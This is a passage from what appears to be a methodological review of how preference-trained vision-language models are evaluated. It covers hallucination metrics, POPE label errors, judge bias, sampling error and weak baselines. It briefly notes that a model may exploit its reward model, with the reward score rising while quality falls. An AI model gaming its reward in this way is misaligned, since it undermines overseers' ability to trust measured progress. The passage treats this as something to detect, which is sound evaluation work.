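MathVista and M3CoT check only the final answer, so faulty reasoning gets full credit if it reaches the right answer. A correct solution gets no credit if the scoring program cannot find its answer. *MIRL* (2026) lists the five kinds of task in MathVista as questions about figures, geometry problems, word problems, textbook questions and general questions about images.

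The format of an answer can greatly affect scores. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared training methods for text-only Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Before this training, the 3B model scored 10.7% when the scoring program required a particular format and 62.9% when it accepted others. At 7B, SimPO, a variant of DPO, beat SFT by 9.4 points under the strict rule, but the format effects Li reports imply a lead of only about 0.6 points under the flexible rule. MPO's training data may produce a similar effect, because they include responses without a clear final answer among the rejected ones.

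### How saying less lowers the hallucination rate

Models tend to name the obvious objects in an image first and the doubtful ones later. Shortening a description therefore removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct mentions, so the hallucination rate falls even though the model perceives the image no better. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) produced this effect without any training. When they changed the prompt from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image", one version of InstructBLIP wrote about 10 words instead of 105, and its per-mention error rate on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

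Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of the gain from preference training this effect can reproduce, using four public models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. At every step of an answer, a language model gives a score to the option of stopping there. Lee raised that score in LLaVA-1.5-7B, without preference training, until the model named the same share of the objects present as each trained model did. The last column of the table gives its error rate at each match.

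| Model | Wrong mentions, % | Objects present that it named, % | Words per caption | Wrong mentions by the untrained model at equal coverage, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 7.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 6.3 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 6.8 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 84 | 10.6 |

Early stopping alone reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's gain, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO's gain was too small to estimate the share reliably. On AMBER, early stopping reproduced 20% of RLAIF-V's gain but all of CSR's.

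RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the untrained model's but name 2.2 kinds of object on average instead of 3.2, so caption length does not reveal the loss of coverage. When Lee matched the number of words instead of the coverage, early stopping reproduced at most 22% of the gain for the first three models. Making these models write more recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage on the CHAIR photographs, and at least 94% of the added mentions repeated objects that the caption had already named. The untrained model's caption of the same image named about half of the objects that the trained models missed.

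*mDPO* reports coverage alongside the hallucination rate for AMBER, which makes such losses visible but does not settle how to weigh the two. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) combines them in a single score with an adjustable weight. Comparing models at equal coverage avoids the need to choose a weight. On a standard measure that weighs the two equally, none of the four models was significantly better than the untrained one.

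Lee's results cover only one old base model and one prompt, but methods that change how a model chooses its words, without further training, show the same pattern. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six such methods on three models. Lower hallucination rates went with lower coverage (correlations of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER). The methods also rarely helped on MMStar, a test that excludes questions a model can answer without the image. Only two of the 18 method-model combinations improved fine-grained perception by more than one point.

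### Yes-or-no bias and wrong labels in POPE

POPE avoids the coverage problem, but a model's score also depends on how readily it says "yes" or "no". RLAIF-V, which hallucinated least in its captions, scored 3.4 to 5.6 points below the untrained model on POPE because it said "yes" less often. When Lee shifted the untrained model's answers towards "no" until it said "yes" as often as each trained model, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of that model's.

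Rewording the questions has an even larger effect. Yan, Zhang and colleagues rewrote POPE's questions in negative form, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" only 2% of the time. Across 20 versions of nine models, scores on the two forms had a correlation of only 0.36. Many of these models are old, and newer ones may handle negation better.

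POPE's labels are also unreliable. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people check every image. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% should have been "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had, for example, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Only 1.7% of the questions labelled "no" were wrong, so POPE tends to favour models that answer "yes" too readily.

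This matters for MPO because Neuhaus and Hein also tested InternVL2.5 with and without it. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | POPE | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 | 91.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B with MPO | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| InternVL2.5-26B with MPO | 88.8 | 88.2 |

After MPO, the 26B model answered "yes" to 58.3% of the original questions, up from 54.0%. Its F1 score fell by 1.3 points with the original labels and 3.1 with the corrected ones. The model detected slightly more of the present objects but wrongly reported many more absent ones. These independent results contrast with the POPE gain that Wang, Chen and colleagues report for InternVL2-8B, and suggest that MPO's effect on hallucination varies between models.

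### Bias in multimodal judges

A judging model can grade free-form answers, but it may make little use of the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4o's choices matched people's 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

One study found that model judges favour the answer with more detail, explanation or context, even when it is wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when people preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. Making the answers equally long only reduced the gap to 45 points, so correcting for length does not remove the bias. People preferred the more informative answer in about two-thirds of the pairs, which inflated the judges' measured accuracy. When the researchers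 balanced the two kinds of pair, accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges by replacing the image with a black one. They measured the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. On a scale from 1 to 10, if y is the original score and y′ the score with the black image, this share is

max(0, y − y′) / (y − 1), averaged over the answers.

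A judge that always gave the lowest score without the image would get 1. Gemini-3-Pro got 0.912, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning 0.680, GPT-5.1 0.192 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.049. If an answer scored 9 with the image, a result of 0.912 would mean that it scored 1.7 without it, and a result of 0.049 would mean that it scored 8.6. Newer or more capable judges therefore do not always rely more on the image.

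MMHal-Bench partly avoids this weakness by giving its judge a reference answer and a list of objects. Even so, Yan, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.75 between its scores and human assessments, and of 0.88 between two runs of the test. For POPE, the correlations were 0.96 and above 0.99. POPE's scoring is therefore consistent, but its labels and its sensitivity to wording limit what the scores mean.

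A related problem arises when the judge and the model that labelled the training pairs come from the same family. VLFeedback and the training pairs for OPA-DPO and ACPO relied on GPT-4 models, so a model trained on this data may learn a style that a GPT-4 judge also prefers. *MM-JudgeBias* cites text-only research in which judges favoured models similar to themselves. How much this affects the multimodal results is unknown, because the papers rarely repeat their evaluations with an unrelated judge.

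Object counts are often biased towards answers that say less, and judges towards answers that say more, so a method that improves both scores is more convincing than one that improves only one.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect scoring rule gives only an estimate, because each test has a limited number of questions. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n of them is

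√(p(1 − p) / n).

About two-thirds of samples would give a score within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% within two. The table gives the standard error for typical scores.

| Test | Size | Typical score | One standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,000 questions | 67% | 1.5 |
| M3CoT | about 2,300 questions | 79% | 0.8 |
| POPE | 9,000 questions about 500 images | 88% | 0.5 |
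| AMBER, per response | 1,004 images | 30% | 1.4 |
| Object HalBench, per response | 300 responses | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 96 questions | 40% | 5.0 |

The MathVista figure is for the subset that most papers use. For POPE, the formula would give an error of 0.3 points, but the three parts of the test repeat the same 1,500 "yes" questions. Allowing for this raises the error to 0.5 points, and it is probably higher still because many questions share an image.

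Published scores are consistent with a test size of 300 responses for Object HalBench and 96 questions for MMHal-Bench. On Object HalBench, rates of 55.7%, 28.0% and 12.3% correspond to 167, 84 and 37 responses. On MMHal-Bench, rates of 31.3% and 32.3% correspond to 30 and 31 questions.

On MathVista, MPO scores 67.0 and DPO with imitation scores 66.4, a difference of six questions out of 1,000. Because both models answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d / n), where d is the share of questions that only one model gets right and n is the number of questions. If d is 10%, the standard error is 1.0 point, which is larger than the 0.6-point gap. It would be 2.1 points if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. With the same questions for both models and d at 10%, a test would need about 11,000 questions for a gap this small to reach two standard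 errors.

MPO's headline gain on MathVista, from 58.3 to 67.0, is much less likely to be due to chance. The difference is 87 questions, or about four standard errors even when the two scores are treated as if they came from separate sets of questions.

MPO's 2.3-point lead over DPO with imitation on MathVision may amount to only seven questions. The full test has 3,040 problems, but the four scores in the comparison (20.4, 23.4, 18.8 and 25.7) all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 304, the size of the official small subset. If the team used that subset, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the lead is less certain than it would be on the full test.

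Small differences on the hallucination tests are just as unreliable. In the comparison of ways to make rejected answers, Object HalBench rates ranged from 7.3% for RLAIF-V to 10.5% for POVID's method. If the methods had been tested on separate samples, that gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so the ranking of the five methods could easily change. MMHal-Bench grades answers from 0 to 6. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 96 questions has a standard error of 0.2. The first evidence for unconditional preference rests on DPO's gain of 0.17 for Bunny-3B, which is smaller than that standard error.

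### Weak baselines and single runs

A new loss can also beat DPO because researchers tuned it more carefully or had a lucky run. Both risks apply to much of the multimodal evidence. For instance, MPO's developers used one learning rate for every loss, and ACPO's developers did not test DPO with imitation.

To see how often new losses beat plain DPO when everything else is the same, Li trained a text-only 1.5B model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no alternative did significantly better than DPO on GSM8K, and SimPO did significantly worse.

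The experiment provides only limited evidence against new losses. ORPO, which includes an imitation loss, scored 53.9 against DPO's 49.8, but even this gap was not significant after correction. The experiment could therefore have missed gains as large as many that multimodal papers report. It also used the same learning rate and β for every loss, which makes the conditions equal but may not suit every method.

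*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) instead tuned β and the learning rate separately for each method. The DPO settings listed for its text-only experiments have β between 0.003 and 0.05 and learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. MPO's developers used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate at least five times as high. The best settings for a vision-language model may differ, but a baseline that uses another method's settings could easily fall short of its best result.

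Results from one model may not carry over to another. In Li's experiments, SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5B and the best at 7B. The 7B result is less certain than it looks. A software fault kept the seeds from changing the order of the data, so repeated runs were identical and the reported standard deviation was zero. Li fixed the fault and reran experiments at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. At 3B, the two corrected DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

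Gains on the training task may not extend to other tasks. The five methods' scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, the source of the training questions, but only 0.5 points on the harder MATH problems. The standard error of each MATH score is about 0.6 points, given the test's 5,000 problems, so the methods were indistinguishable on MATH.

### Training questions that resemble the test

The same concern applies to MathVista, which combines questions from many older datasets with three new ones. Four of its sources, GeoQA+, Geometry3K, GEOS and CLEVR-Math, also supplied mathematics questions for MMPR, according to the list by Wang, Chen and colleagues. Several other MMPR sources, such as IconQA, ScienceQA and ChartQA, also overlap with MathVista.

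Datasets usually keep training and test questions apart, so MMPR does not necessarily contain MathVista's test questions. But a model can become familiar with a dataset's diagrams, wording and answer formats without seeing the exact questions. MathVista is therefore a less independent test of MPO than it appears, though still more independent than M3CoT. The comparison with SFT on the same answers is fairer in this respect, because both models saw the same questions.

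Some contamination may date from before preference training. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies how models answer questions about images they have not received, found that naming the test dataset in the prompt significantly raised accuracy. The paper suggests that models had learned the datasets' patterns and, in some cases, test questions that had leaked. The models also described the missing images much as they described real ones, so a chain of thought full of visual detail does not prove that a model used the image. Running each test with blank images before and after preference training would show how much of a gain is possible without the images.

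### A result that changes with input order

A study from September 2026 shows how a single test condition can hide a harmful change. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave models two passages that contradicted each other and also contradicted what the model already knew. One passage was ordinary text and the other was an image of text. The researchers sampled three answers to each question. If I is the share of questions on which all three answers followed the image, and T the share on which all three followed the text, the preference for the image is

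G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T).

A value of 100 means that the model consistently follows only the image, −100 means that it consistently follows only the text, and 0 means that it follows both equally often. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on pairs in which a factual answer was preferred to one supported by a misleading image. They also tried SFT on examples that taught the model to resist misleading images and compare sources.

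| Training | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −68.9 | +68.5 |
| After DPO | −88.1 | +65.6 |
| Before SFT | −69.0 | +73.8 |
| After SFT | −67.1 | +52.0 |

When the text came first, the model followed the image 5.3 times as often as the text, and DPO reduced this to 4.8 times. When the image came first, the model followed the text 5.4 times as often as the image, and DPO increased this to about 16 times. Testing only the text-first order would have shown a small improvement and missed this increase.

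This result is largely due to the pairs, which penalised answers taken from misleading images but never answers taken from misleading text. A model can satisfy such pairs by relying less on images in general. SFT moved both values closer to zero, but it used additional data, so the comparison does not show that its loss is better. The experiment also used only one model, and images of text instead of photographs. Even so, the result is a reason to vary the order of inputs when testing methods that are claimed to change how much a model relies on images.

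### How to measure stability

None of the benchmark scores directly measures stability, although many of these methods are intended to improve it. Accuracy can rise under DPO while more responses become unusable, as happened with InternVL2-8B.

The simplest measurement is to plot the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers separately on pairs held back from training, because the margin between them would not reveal likelihood displacement on its own. The plot should also include the lowest tenth of the chosen rewards, since averages can hide problems in a minority of pairs. For online training, researchers should plot the reward model's score beside an independent measure of quality. If the score rises while measured quality falls, the model is probably exploiting the reward.

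To test whether a model can finish an answer, evaluators need to count the responses that repeat themselves, reach the length limit or contain no extractable answer, because rewards do not measure this. They should use the same prompts and length limit for every method. They should also report accuracy on all questions alongside accuracy on finished answers, so that readers can tell better reasoning from better formatting.

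Repeating training with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this for an online method, VEP-RL, and its baseline, DAPO. Using the same three seeds for both, VEP-RL beat DAPO by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points on an average of 14 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 1.6 to 4.7 points. Three runs per method were enough to show a real gain on those tests, but not to measure it precisely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also repeats its text-only experiments with three seeds. The standard deviations were 0.3 to 0.5 points, much smaller than the method's gains of 3.9 to 4.6 points over DPO.

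A few successful runs are weak evidence that a method never collapses. If none of five runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. With three runs, it could be as high as 63%. Showing that collapse is rare therefore takes many runs, and researchers could use small models to reduce the compute needed.

A stable method should work over a reasonable range of learning rates. Researchers could train each method at several rates and report the range over which that method improves on the starting model without producing more unusable answers. This would test the stability claim more directly than a single score at the best rate.

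Multimodal papers rarely report more than one or two of these measurements. The MPO paper counts unusable responses and varies the learning rate for its own method, the ACPO paper plots the rewards, and the CW-DPO paper averages its results over five runs. Many others report only benchmark scores, sometimes from a single run, and describe training as stable because those scores went up.

### The case for the reported gains

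The strongest argument for the method papers' claims is that their main results do not depend on any one test or run. MPO raised the average reasoning score of all seven InternVL3 models and all eight InternVL3.5 models. If MPO had no effect and each result were an independent coin toss, the probability of 15 gains would be about 1 in 33,000. The results are not fully independent, because the models share training data and test questions, but random variation between training runs is still very unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

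Human evaluation avoids the faults of automated judges. Experts rated mDPO's answers at least as good as DPO's in 89% of cases, but this figure includes ties, so it is stronger evidence that mDPO did no harm than that it usually helped.

Some comparisons also control for alternative explanations. For example, MPO is compared with SFT on the same chosen answers, and Liang and colleagues compare two models on images where both had named the same real objects. In Lee's tests, RLAIF-V's error rate was still 4.3 to 5.0 points lower than the untrained model's at equal coverage. RLAIF-V was also the only one of the four models whose preference for real objects was both strong and dependent on the image.

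The evidence is strongest for large gains over an untrained model. It is much weaker for claims that one loss is better than another, because those gaps are often smaller than the sampling error and few teams have repeated the runs. The 15 gains, for example, all come from the same mixture of losses, so they can't be used to compare losses.
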